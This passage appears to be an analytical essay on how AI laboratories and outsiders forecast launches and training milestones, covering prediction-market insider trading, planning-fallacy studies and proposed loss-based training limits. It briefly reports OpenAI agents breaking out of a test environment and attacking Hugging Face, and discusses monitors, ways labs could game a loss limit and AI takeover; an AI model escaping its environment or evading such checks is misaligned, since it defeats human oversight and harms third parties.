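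xAI could not have claimed to have met this target. Anyone with an account could see whether Grok 3 was available, so it didn't matter who had written the definition. If Musk had instead said that xAI would finish *training* the model by the end of the year, outsiders would have had to take his word for the date, and a miss of a few days would have been easy to overlook.

The delay is also an imperfect test of Musk's foresight. People often underestimate how long their own projects will take, and he may have done so here. But xAI could have met the date by releasing an earlier, weaker version in December. Delaying a model until it is good enough makes the forecast less accurate, but it may well be a better decision than releasing the model unfinished on the promised day.

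### Questions for the 2028 target

OpenAI's second target is more than a year away, and the public could learn more from it if the company separated its forecast from its plan. It would be useful to know whether OpenAI, if it fell behind, would add chips and staff, accept a later date, or leave out some safety work.

In the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI says it still met its September target. In August it put further restrictions on Astra, and the computing power used for models of that class fell by another 59% in a week, though researchers moved to other models, which made up for about 85% of the fall. Pausing work on one model therefore need not slow the whole programme much. But Kahn reports that Pachocki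 expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common, so the 2028 date depends partly on how often OpenAI chooses to slow down.

Whether OpenAI meets its target also depends on who judges the result and which description they use. In October 2025 the target was a fully automated researcher. In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* of an "internal belief" that by March 2028 AI systems "may" be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its staff. In September the company again said it was making progress towards "an automated AI researcher". If people still ran every project, OpenAI could meet the June description but fail the October one.

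The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* leaves open whether OpenAI changed its wording in June for technical or social reasons. If full automation turned out to be harder than expected, OpenAI changed its forecast. If the company came to think that full automation was undesirable, as the June essay suggests, it changed its plan, and its forecast of what it could build might be the same as before.

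In the livestream, Altman used the phrases "plausible" and "a realistic shot" for OpenAI's prospects, but someone could use either phrase for a chance of 0.3 or of 0.8. A numerical chance of success if OpenAI keeps trying would be more useful, and the company could give one without predicting its own decisions. Suppose it gave itself a 0.6 chance of building the automated researcher by March 2028 at its present level of effort. An outsider who thought OpenAI had a 0.8 chance of keeping up that effort, and a 0.1 chance of success if it slowed down, would put the overall chance of success at 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50. If OpenAI missed the date after a long pause, the outsider would know not to count the miss against the company's 0.6 estimate.

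## Employees who bet on their own company's launches

People now place real bets on what AI laboratories will do, unlike the director's imaginary bets on her own training run. On prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, users trade tickets that pay a dollar if a stated event happens, such as OpenAI releasing a new model by a certain date. A ticket priced at 30 cents is worth buying for anyone who thinks the event is more than 30% likely. Some of the buyers may work at the company they are betting on.

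### Suspicious trades and one dismissal

In December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new large language model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000, according to The Information. The Information also reported suspicions that such traders work at the companies they bet on, but the trades don't show who placed them.

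The data firm Unusual Whales looked for similar trades on OpenAI events since March 2023. Polymarket's ledger is public but identifies traders only by their digital wallet addresses. The firm flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades, based on factors such as account age, trading history and stake size. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser in 2025, 13 wallets that had never traded before staked $309,486 on the right outcome. These figures come from a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*.

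The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that employees were involved. The 13 wallets could have belonged to 13 people or to one, and that person could have been a journalist with a good source. A search for new accounts with large, well-timed bets will also pick out some lucky outsiders. Matt Saincome, the head of Unusual Whales, told WIRED that his data show such trading by technology workers "happening all over the place", but his evidence is the pattern of the bets, not the identity of the bettors.

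WIRED's findings about OpenAI's staff are narrower. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told employees in early 2026 that the company had dismissed someone for using confidential information "in connection with external prediction markets". OpenAI did not name the person or describe the trades, so outsiders can't connect the dismissal with any of the flagged wallets.

### Knowing the date and setting it

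Suppose tickets on a launch this week cost 30 cents, and an employee has seen the plan to launch on Thursday. Launches sometimes slip, so her credence that the launch will happen this week is 0.9. Like the director's colleague who could not choose the run, she can't affect the outcome, so she has an ordinary betting rate of 0.9.

An executive who sets a launch date can decide the outcome of her own bet. She can bet that the product will launch on that date and then confirm it, or bet against the launch and postpone it.

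Many employees have only partial control over a launch. An engineer who runs the final tests can't order a launch, but he could delay one by reporting a fault that doesn't exist. If he is willing to do that, he should pay up to 90 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the launch happens, and up to a dollar for the opposite ticket. Those prices add up to $1.90, so they can't both be his credences, which would add up to 1. The first price is an ordinary betting rate, but the second isn't, because he can make that ticket pay out himself.

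People outside technology companies also bet on outcomes they can influence. *Prediction markets have sparked a golden age of insider trading* (Roberts, 2026) mentions a candidate for governor of California who bet on his own candidacy. A candidate can ensure that he loses an election, though not that he wins. Kalshi has since said it will preemptively block politicians and athletes from certain markets.

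Roberts reports that Polymarket's rules of March 2026 forbid trading on stolen confidential information, trading on illegal tips, and betting by anyone in a position to shape the outcome. The rules thus treat a trader's knowledge and her control over the outcome as separate problems.

One argument for allowing informed bets is that they reveal information. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, once praised his site for creating a "financial incentive to divulge information to the market" (quoted in Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*). When an employee who has seen the plan buys tickets, she pushes the price from 0.3 towards 0.9 and other people learn something, although she may be breaking her employer's rules. An undecided executive has no such information to divulge, and buying tickets only gives her a new reason to prefer one date. OpenAI's policy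 forbids using confidential information for personal gain, which would cover both of them, so the dismissal doesn't show whether the dismissed employee had any control over the events in question.

One of the flagged bets concerned a decision that people had yet to make. In November 2023, two days after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, a new wallet bet that he would return and made over $16,000. Someone can leak the planned date of a browser launch, but Altman's return still depended on what he and the board would agree to, so even a well-informed employee would have been predicting what other people would decide. Such a prediction is compatible with the crowding-out thesis, which would have applied to Altman because he could have refused to come back.

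### Whether a company deliberates as one agent

People also speak of OpenAI itself as deciding when to launch. If a company is a single agent, the thesis should rule out its having credences about its own launches while it deliberates, which Hájek finds especially implausible. He suggests the reason may lie in a common defence of the thesis. According to this defence, deciding requires a first-person view of oneself and predicting requires a third-person view, and nobody can take both at once, just as nobody can see the duck-rabbit drawing as a duck and as a rabbit at the same moment. Hájek replies that a person can have a credence without being aware of it. Groups have no experiences, so they can't have trouble switching between the two views.

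A defender's best answer is that Levi's and Spohn's own arguments don't depend on experience. If a board could bet the company's money on a launch it was about to decide on, it could win any small bet by making the decision it had bet on, as the director can. Spohn thinks the probability that a person will do something is useless to that person in deciding whether to do it, and the probability of a launch would be just as useless to the board in deciding whether to launch. The defender can add that the estimates people share inside a company are its forecasters', not the board's, and that the forecasters play the part of the digital assistant in Liu and Price's example.

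This seems a good answer, but it narrows the thesis to the few people who make the choice, and they may not be of one mind. Suppose a board of five will decide on a launch by majority vote. One member thinks that each of the other four will vote for it with probability 0.6, independently of one another. If she votes for the launch, it needs at least two of their votes, and if she votes against, it needs at least three:

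P(launch, given she votes for) = 1 − 0.4⁴ − 4 × 0.6 × 0.4³ = 0.82,

P(launch, given she votes against) = 4 × 0.6³ × 0.4 + 0.6⁴ = 0.48.

While a board member is undecided, she can say only that the probability of a launch is between 0.48 and 0.82. Once she decides to vote for it, she can say 0.82, even though the board hasn't met. All five members could decide how to vote the night before the meeting, and each could have a different forecast.

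A defender of the thesis then has to say either that the board is still deliberating that night although none of its members is, or that it has finished deliberating and only has to count the votes. The second description seems more natural, and it leaves every member free to forecast the result. The thesis applies to a company most clearly when one executive can set the date alone, because her deliberation is then the company's.

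### Before the decision opens and after it closes

Under the thesis, a company can't forecast a launch outright only while it is deciding whether to go ahead. If it begins deciding in October whether to launch in November, it has to drop any probability it gave that launch in September. Once it has chosen November, it can give an outright probability again, perhaps 0.9 to allow for delays.

Some comparisons remain possible even in October. Hájek observes that someone choosing a wine can judge that she is more likely to have red wine than to have red wine followed by port. A company can likewise judge that a November launch is at least as likely as a November launch with a price cut. A defender could accept this, since a launch with a price cut is still a launch and the comparison holds whatever the company prefers. Hájek's diner also thinks she is even less likely to drink a shot of petrol,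 which the restaurant also offers. Logic alone doesn't settle that comparison, but a defender could say that she was never seriously considering petrol.

A company can also end its deliberation early by adopting a rule. Hájek describes someone who tosses a fair coin to choose between two equally good wines, and should therefore have a credence of ½ in choosing each. Suppose a board resolves to release a model if and only if it passes a safety test, and believes the model has a 0.8 probability of passing. If the board is certain it will follow the rule, its credence in a release is also 0.8.

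The board may not be certain what it would do if the model failed. It would then have to choose again, under pressure from customers and competitors. Levi and Spohn would let the board assign a probability to that later choice, because it is not making the choice yet. If the board thinks there is a 0.25 chance that it would release the model despite the failure, its forecast of a release becomes 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85. The accuracy of the 0.25 depends on how well people predict their own behavior, which researchers have tested in companies and among students.

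### Markets inside companies

*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) examines markets that Google, Ford and the materials company Koch Industries ran for their own staff. At Google, 1,465 employees traded between 2005 and 2007. Google set up the markets to forecast its quarterly goals, such as whether a team would finish a product on time, but it also ran many on outside news and on fun topics meant to attract traders. Traders used an artificial currency that Google exchanged for raffle tickets, with prizes worth about $25 to $100 per active trader. Prizes this small gave engineers hardly any reason to finish or delay a project to win a bet.

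The researchers compared the market prices with experts' forecasts made at about the same time. They used the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between forecast and result and so gives heavy weight to large misses.

| Company | What staff forecast | Expert forecast used for comparison | Error of the market relative to the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Demand for its products | Ranges set by a product manager or other expert | 27% lower |
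| Ford | Weekly sales of six models | The company's official forecast | 26% lower |
| Koch | Economic figures | Ranges or thresholds set by an expert | 8 to 9% lower |

Ford's official forecasters were probably the strongest competition, since the company plans production around their figures. But that comparison covers only 13 weeks, and a difference this large could arise by chance about one time in ten.

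None of these comparisons involves a choice by the people trading. Prices were much less accurate for events that depended more on Google's own staff. The researchers' estimates imply that a 50-cent ticket on a project finishing on time was worth only about 25 cents. They found no clear optimism about demand or product quality, and traders were, if anything, too pessimistic about outside events.

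Members of a project team and their friends made about a tenth of the trades. They tended to bet on success but made no reliable profit. Experienced programmers at headquarters were less optimistic and earned more. Team members may have wanted to impress their managers, since Google displayed the prices on the home page of its internal website. They may also have believed in their projects. The price of optimistic tickets rose by 3 to 4 cents after Google's share price rose by 2%, and the effect soon faded, which looks more like a change of mood than a strategy.

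New employees were especially optimistic about deadlines. Google advised teams to set goals they would meet about 65% of the time, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest that new employees had not yet learned that deadlines were goals, not forecasts. Anyone outside OpenAI who reads its dated targets as predictions could make the same mistake. At Google, the optimism had largely disappeared by the end of the period, as traders gained experience and the less successful ones dropped out.

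Ford also ran markets on which new car features would appeal to focus groups, and prices were too high for features that had only mixed support among employees. Backing a feature always meant buying a ticket, so prices could have been high because traders preferred buying to selling. Cowgill and Zitzewitz single out only Google's optimism in the version they published two years later (2015).

Market prices can also influence the managers whose success they predict. Google had failed for six quarters in a row to hire a senior executive for a new project, and its staff had bet heavily that it would fail again. At a company meeting, another executive joked about being "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing", then announced changes to the plan. Google made the hire that quarter. The traders' pessimism may have contributed to the hire, though one success can't show that it did. The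 researchers had hoped to test the effect by randomly choosing which goals would have a market, but Google had too few goals.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies, however, where senior management had a prediction market closed or restricted after it forecast trouble for a project. A company's surviving forecasts may therefore be more flattering than the full set its employees would have made.

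A different kind of market, the *decision market*, could supply the conditional forecasts that a decider needs. Its organisers cancel all trades and refund the traders if the company doesn't take the option the market is about. The director could open one market on whether the model would pass its test after a large run and another on whether it would pass after a small one. Prices of 0.70 and 0.20 would give her both forecasts without anyone having to predict her choice. But the prices could mislead her if traders expect her to order the large run only when she has private evidence that it will go well. They would then pay more in the first market than the large run by itself would justify.

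### Predicting one's own work and conduct

Google's optimism about deadlines closely resembles the *planning fallacy*, the tendency to expect one's own project to go to plan while knowing that most similar projects have run late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their final-year theses. Those who finished before record-keeping ended had predicted an average of 33.9 days and took an average of 55.5. Fewer than a third of the students finished by the date they had given as their best estimate. About half missed even the date they had predicted for a case where everything went as badly as it could.

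The predictions were still informative, because students who expected to take longer generally did. Someone who knew the size of the bias could have added about 22 days to each prediction and removed most of the average error, though not the differences between individual students.

Reminding people of their record doesn't reliably help. In another of the experiments, students recalled that they usually finished assignments about a day before the deadline, then predicted that they would finish the next one much earlier. The bias disappeared only when they also had to describe how their usual problems might delay this assignment. Their predictions were then as likely to be too late as too early, but they were no closer to the actual dates.

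The researchers also asked 123 students, as observers, to predict when another person would finish an upcoming computer assignment. Each student received information about that person, including the person's own prediction.

| | Average number of days |
|---|---|
| Predicted by the person doing the assignment | 5.5 |
| Predicted by observers | 8.5 |
| Actually taken | 6.8 |

The observers thought more about past performance and possible obstacles, but they overestimated how long the work would take and were no more accurate than the people doing it. The average of the two predictions, 7.0 days, was closer to the actual time than either one. An outsider who doubts a laboratory's schedule may likewise expect too long a delay.

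Later research mostly finds the same bias, with some exceptions. *Backward planning* reports it in a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks, but *Self-regulation of time* reports that researchers disagree about whether people more often underestimate or overestimate how long tasks take. In *The Planning Fallacy in the Orthopedic Operating Room*, Katt, Tawfik and colleagues (2021) asked nine surgeons to estimate times for 759 operations. The surgeons underestimated the total time in the operating room by 17.3%, but not the time they themselves would spend operating. They were most accurate about the part they controlled, the opposite of the pattern at Google, perhaps because they had done the same operations many times.

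It is also uncertain why people underestimate how long their work will take. Buehler and colleagues think that people picture the plan succeeding and ignore their past experience. *Belief in optimism might be more problematic than actual optimism* describes a rival explanation, that people remember earlier tasks as shorter than they were. Accurate records of a laboratory's past projects would correct faulty memories, but might do little for staff who don't think the past applies to them.

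Finishing a thesis depends on ability and luck as well as choice. Nicholas Epley and David Dunning (2000) tested predictions of simpler acts. *The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013) summarises their experiments. Students predicted what they and other students would do in a situation with some moral or civic pressure to act. The researchers then observed how many acted.

| Act | Predicted for oneself | Predicted for others | Actually did it |
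|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a daffodil for a cancer charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Vote in a US presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
| Cooperate with a partner in a game that rewards betrayal | 84% | 64% | 61% |

The students' predictions were too favourable about everyone, but much more so about themselves. Their self-predictions were also little better than other people's predictions at distinguishing who would act from who would not. In one of the voting studies, strangers who knew five facts about a person's interest in the election predicted that person's behaviour almost as well as the person did (a correlation of 0.48, compared with 0.51). Dunning's explanation is that people know how circumstances constrain others but believe their own intentions will prevail.

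People would also like to think that they would hold back a model that had failed a safety test. If the board in the earlier example made the students' mistake, it would underestimate the chance that it would release the model anyway. If that chance were 0.5 instead of 0.25, the overall probability of a release would be 0.90 instead of 0.85. The experiments involved students and small favours, so they suggest the direction of the board's error but not its size.

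This evidence is compatible with the crowding-out thesis. Levi and Spohn allow people to predict their later choices, as the students did when they expected to buy daffodils and Google's engineers did when they bet on their deadlines. Levi and Spohn would object to a credence about a present choice, even a perfectly accurate one.

The two problems also have different remedies. A laboratory that recorded the expected and actual launch dates of its models could measure its bias and correct later forecasts. An executive could use the same record to see how often she had postponed launches, but on Levi's and Spohn's view it couldn't give her a probability for the launch she was now deciding on. She could ask an outsider for that probability, although the outsider's forecast might be no more accurate than one of her own.

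## OpenAI's loss trend, read by those who can stop it and those who cannot

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has a good deal of say in his company's plans, while the engineers who bet on Google's deadlines had little in theirs. In November 2026, he published the pretraining losses of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He extended the trend to predict what was coming and proposed that developers agree on points where they would stop following it.

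### A forecast and a limit

Pachocki thinks that most of what AI systems can do comes from training a model to predict a very large amount of text, and that other methods mainly make use of the intelligence this produces. He therefore wants developers to compare their models by loss. He admits that publishing OpenAI's loss figures lets competitors see where it stands, but he considers shared safety measures urgent enough to justify doing so.

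*OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), from the German news site KIberblick, lists the main numbers and the abilities that Pachocki associates with them. OpenAI measures the loss per *token*, which is a word or a piece of a word. Reversing the logarithm in the loss gives the geometric average of the probabilities that the model assigned to the correct next tokens.

| Model | Loss | Average probability of the correct token | Abilities that came with it |
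|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| Forecast | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Further "transformative capabilities" |

Soon after OpenAI switched to a model at about 0.76, solutions to long-unsolved math problems appeared one after another in a single thread on its internal chat. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in AI research as soon as 2027.

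*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes in full the paragraph containing both Pachocki's forecast and his proposal. "Extrapolating from recent progress", Pachocki expects the new capabilities "as we enter" the range from 0.68 to 0.70. He doesn't know what they will be, and says developers may not be testing for them. He also expects the main ways of auditing models to get worse. He proposes "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, which developers would commit not to cross until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

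"As we enter" implies that the arrival is settled, as an outsider who had fitted a line to the figures might assume. Under the proposal, however, developers could postpone it. The two are compatible if the forecast is conditional, meaning that a model with a loss of 0.70 would probably have important new abilities if one were trained. Levi and Spohn would object only if Pachocki also said how likely OpenAI was to train such a model while he was still deciding whether it should.

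The forecast is also Pachocki's reason for wanting a limit. If developers heed the warning and stop at 0.72, nobody will enter the range when the trend suggests, but it would be unfair to call the forecast wrong. Askell's prediction machine failed because Bob defied its prediction, whereas Pachocki would presumably be glad if developers defied his.

His conditional forecast is also hard to check because "transformative capabilities" could cover almost any impressive result. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a comment by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

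### Amodei's objection to the dice

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already called for a slowdown. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents also worried him. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time to work on alignment.

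In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, written in November, Amodei (2026) thinks the probability of an AI disaster depends on what people do. It depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. Amodei therefore considers it fundamentally wrong to see building AI as rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, as was common.

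Suppose the chance of a disaster is 1% if developers are careful and 20% if they are careless. An outsider who gives them an even chance of being careful arrives at

0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.105.

Her 10.5% depends on the developers' choice as well as the technology, so she should change it when she learns what they have chosen. She can reasonably use it until then, but a developer shouldn't treat it as given, because the developer is choosing between 1% and 20%.

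Amodei writes of AI's risks that with the right choices "we can make them very small". This is a forecast of what happens if developers make the right choices, without an estimate of how likely they are to make them. Voters and legislators need that estimate when they consider how far to rely on companies' good intentions.

Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. The crowding-out thesis allows him to make this prediction about a later choice, but outsiders may want to give it a lower probability than he does. Many of the students who expected to buy a daffodil didn't, and Anthropic would give up far more by stopping than they would have by buying a flower.

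### Why the loss began to fall faster

Outsiders quickly began to analyse OpenAI's figures. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to them, leaving out one unreleased internal model. In their fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since.

The second line covers only about nine months, so its slope is uncertain. METR now estimates that the recent fall is between four and ten times the earlier rate, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

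Neither Epoch's index of scores on ability tests nor a similar one from METR shows such a break in early 2026. METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested a reason in a research note on 5 December. METR reviews these notes less thoroughly than its reports. A model can get better at predicting each token or at using many tokens, for instance by reasoning at length before it answers. The second kind of progress raises test scores but hardly changes the loss. The researchers think the balance between the two has shifted from one OpenAI model to another.

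The timing of the two series is consistent with this explanation. Epoch's index began rising faster in April 2024, while OpenAI's loss was almost flat, and the loss began falling faster in 2026, when the index stayed on its trend. If the explanation is right, a loss that falls seven times faster doesn't mean that abilities are growing seven times faster.

Anthropic's losses, which Kaplan published on 4 December, also seem to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than in OpenAI's. METR thinks this difference may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's barely moved. If so, OpenAI's slow earlier progress also needs explaining.

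In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) suggests an explanation for the break in the trend. gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems with a model known as Spud, which appeared in about March 2026, close to the break. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI applied a backlog of ordinary human research, then used computing power it already had for a few larger runs. gw doesn't say this is definitely true, only that other explanations have to be more convincing.

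The reason the loss began falling faster matters a great deal for anyone extending the line. On gw's account, OpenAI is using up a backlog, which it can do only once, so the fall should slow down again. If the cause is instead AI's help in building better AI, which Amodei credits for the industry's faster progress, the fall could continue at the new rate or speed up further. No one can tell from nine months of losses which explanation is right.

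The break could also be partly an artifact. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the graph's shape comes from how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and OpenAI admits it had little held-out data. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Loss is averaged per token, so if a model's prediction errors on a file add up to 90, the loss is 0.75 when the file is divided into 120 tokens and 0.90 when it is divided into 100. If the new tokenizer produced fewer tokens and nobody corrected for this, the later models would look worse than they were. That could explain some of the flat stretch, but not a fall that began two years later.

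### Dates for the forecast range

Suppose OpenAI's loss was 0.76 on 22 November 2026, the day Pachocki published his figures, and keeps falling in a straight line. At the recent rate of 0.156 a year, falling another 0.06 to reach 0.70 would take 0.38 years, or less than five months. At the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, it would take 2.7 years.

A rate between the two is more suitable if gw is right and the burst in 2026 made up for lost time. From GPT-4's release in March 2023 to November 2026, the loss fell from 0.91 to 0.76, an average of about 0.041 a year.

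| Fall in loss per year | Reaches 0.70 | Reaches 0.68 | Reaches 0.70 after a six-month halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.156 (since February 2026) | April 2027 | May 2027 | October 2027 |
| 0.041 (average since GPT-4) | May 2028 | November 2028 | November 2028 |
| 0.022 (before February 2026) | August 2029 | July 2030 | February 2030 |

The choice of rate changes the date by more than two years, compared with six months for the halt. OpenAI may also be further along than the example assumes, because the internal model that METR left out has a lower loss than the company's released models.

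The loss also cannot keep falling in a straight line, because it has a floor. Pachocki says nobody knows where the floor is, and small improvements close to it would amount to large steps. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38% of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.60, and 60% if it is 0.66. In the second case, the drop would probably be harder to achieve.

An outsider can combine the dates with her view of OpenAI. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the recent rate continues, and a 0.3 chance that OpenAI halts for six months, whatever the rate. Then

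P(loss of 0.70 by the end of June 2027) = 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.

She could also average the dates. At the recent rate, weighting April at 0.7 and October at 0.3 gives early June. OpenAI would not enter the range then under either plan, so a probability for each deadline is more informative than one average date.

An OpenAI executive who has to decide on the halt, and who shares the outsider's view of the rate, would put the chance of reaching 0.70 by the end of June at 0.6 if the company carries on and 0 if it halts. By Levi's and Spohn's thesis, she can't combine these into a single probability while she is deciding. If she announced 0.42 anyway, competitors who knew her other two figures could work out that she gave carrying on a probability of 0.7, which might be useful to them.

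A later deadline avoids this difficulty. At the recent rate, a halt would only delay OpenAI's reaching 0.70 from April to October, so the probability that it gets there by the end of 2027 is 0.6 whether or not it halts. She can announce that probability without implying anything about her decision.

The executive can choose to halt, but under Pachocki's proposal the limit would stay in force until developers reached the milestone, so she can't set its length. If the milestone is a successor to today's monitors, someone has to invent one first, and as Popper argued, she can't predict when that will happen by working out the invention in advance. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman doubts that developers will soon have any way to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. If he is right, a company that meant to stop for six months might have to either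 stop for much longer or break its commitment.

### What laboratories would do under a limit

Kaplan welcomed Pachocki's proposal and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but he sees drawbacks in a limit based on loss. In Lorica's summary, one is that laboratories would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which the loss doesn't measure and which has its own alignment problems. Another is that they could spend the waiting time looking for better training methods.

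These are forecasts of what laboratories would choose, and Kaplan works for one of them, Anthropic. Anthropic may be tempted to shift its effort to reinforcement learning, but it can decide not to. It can only predict what its competitors will do, and the prediction that they would make this shift is a good reason to write the limit more broadly.

To estimate the second drawback, suppose OpenAI halts from 22 November 2026 to 22 May 2027, but its researchers keep finding improvements at the recent pace and can apply them all on the day the halt ends. Ignoring the time a new run takes, the loss would drop immediately from 0.76 to 0.76 − 0.078 = 0.682. OpenAI would enter the forecast range in late May instead of mid-April, so a six-month halt would delay it by only six weeks. If it could apply half of the improvements immediately, the delay would be three months.

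Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) call this stored-up progress an *overhang* in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They belong to the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, and they cite its latest timelines update as one reason a slowdown is urgent. They point out that someone could also leak or steal the unused methods. But nearly every way of slowing AI creates some overhang, and they think the overhang makes a limit harmful only if the later burst of progress outweighs the time gained. They conclude that a limit on loss would be good, though less good than other proposals.

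They also worry that laboratories could cheat. One could build a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Because the model gives Z a probability of zero, its loss on any text containing Z is infinite, so it would never cross the limit. An auditor would notice this at once, but subtler tricks might be hard to tell from honest changes, such as a new tokenizer or training a model to predict several tokens at a time. Pachocki doesn't say who would judge such cases, even though, as with the research intern, whoever controls the measure can change the result without changing the model.

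Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that later training stages could already turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. Such a system could probably build still smarter ones despite the limit. In that case, OpenAI could keep its loss above 0.70 and still produce the transformative capabilities that Pachocki expects below that level.

The project prefers to limit the share of computing power that companies devote to making AI more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give the example of a company that cuts this share from 64% to 19%, moving the freed computing power to customers and safety work. They roughly estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems rapidly build ever better AI systems, by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI from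 taking over, so governments should use it to prepare something more durable.

Their estimate compares a future with the cap to one without it, so an executive considering the cap can use the figure as easily as an outsider can. The outsider also has to multiply it by the chance that companies adopt the cap. If she puts that chance at 0.2, her expected delay is 0.2 years, or about ten weeks.

### What each side knows

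Outsiders need facts for their calculations that laboratories rarely publish. Kaplan says that public estimates of the computing power used to train Claude models have typically been too high, and that Anthropic trained most of those it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Such errors distort other forecasts. Suppose an analyst believes that a new model took four times as much computing power to train as its predecessor, when both took the same amount. She will attribute the improvement to more computing power, when it came from better methods. She will then overestimate how much a cap on computing power would slow progress, and underestimate how much progress researchers could make if they continued to work during a halt.

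Outsiders can run only small experiments of their own. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tests whether better data or better model designs had contributed more to progress. Patel and Han trained models using different combinations of publicly known training recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. They couldn't compare the models by loss because the training data varied, so they used the results of ten fairly easy tests. By 2025, better data had cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7.

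Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times fewer than 10²⁶. The proportions may be quite different in a large laboratory, which also has unpublished data and methods. OpenAI's researchers could check this with records they already have, and could also settle whether gw is right about the backlog.

Outsiders have better evidence about what OpenAI will decide. Altman called Pachocki's post the most important thing the company had published in a while, and OpenAI had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer. But when Davidmanheim criticised the proposal, OpenAI employees replied that it wasn't a specific proposal yet. An outsider can weigh this evidence and give a halt a probability of 0.3. On Hájek's view, an OpenAI executive can do the same, and she has also heard the internal arguments. Levi and Spohn would have her leave that estimate to others.

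Amodei's plan would create a group of people who could see a laboratory's training plans but have no vote on them. He wants every leading developer to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has begun to work with some. Their task is to verify safety practices, report incidents and help assess alignment. They would also be well placed to forecast, and even a strict follower of Levi could ask them for an outright forecast.

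### Rivals

A laboratory that halts its own training still has to predict what its competitors will do. Suppose laboratories A and B each have an independent 0.6 chance of reaching the forecast range by the end of June 2027 if they don't halt. If neither halts, the chance that at least one gets there is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. If only A halts, the chance is still 0.6. A's director can therefore lower the chance by 0.24 by halting, but she has to treat the remaining 0.6 as a forecast about B.

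Now suppose she can sign a joint limit that takes effect only if B signs as well. She thinks B will sign with probability 0.5 and, if the limit takes effect, will keep to it with probability 0.9. If B signs and then cheats, it has its usual 0.6 chance of reaching the range. If B refuses to sign, neither laboratory halts. After she signs, the chance that somebody reaches the range is therefore

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.03 + 0.42 = 0.45.

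| What laboratory A does | Chance that at least one laboratory reaches the range |
|---|---|
| Carries on | 0.84 |
| Halts alone | 0.60 |
| Signs the joint limit | 0.45 |

With these numbers, offering to halt together does more than halting alone, even though B may refuse. The offer gives B a way to stop without falling behind. A's director therefore has some influence over B's training, though she can't control it.

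Her credence of 0.5 that B will sign is acceptable even under the strict thesis, because signing is B's decision. But if the two laboratories negotiate as one body, that body chooses whether there will be a limit, and Levi and Spohn would not let it assign a probability to its own choice. The case resembles the board of five, in which each member can forecast the others' votes. If a government imposed the limit, both directors could treat it as something to predict. Amodei expects some kinds of coordination between companies to need government support because they are legally difficult.

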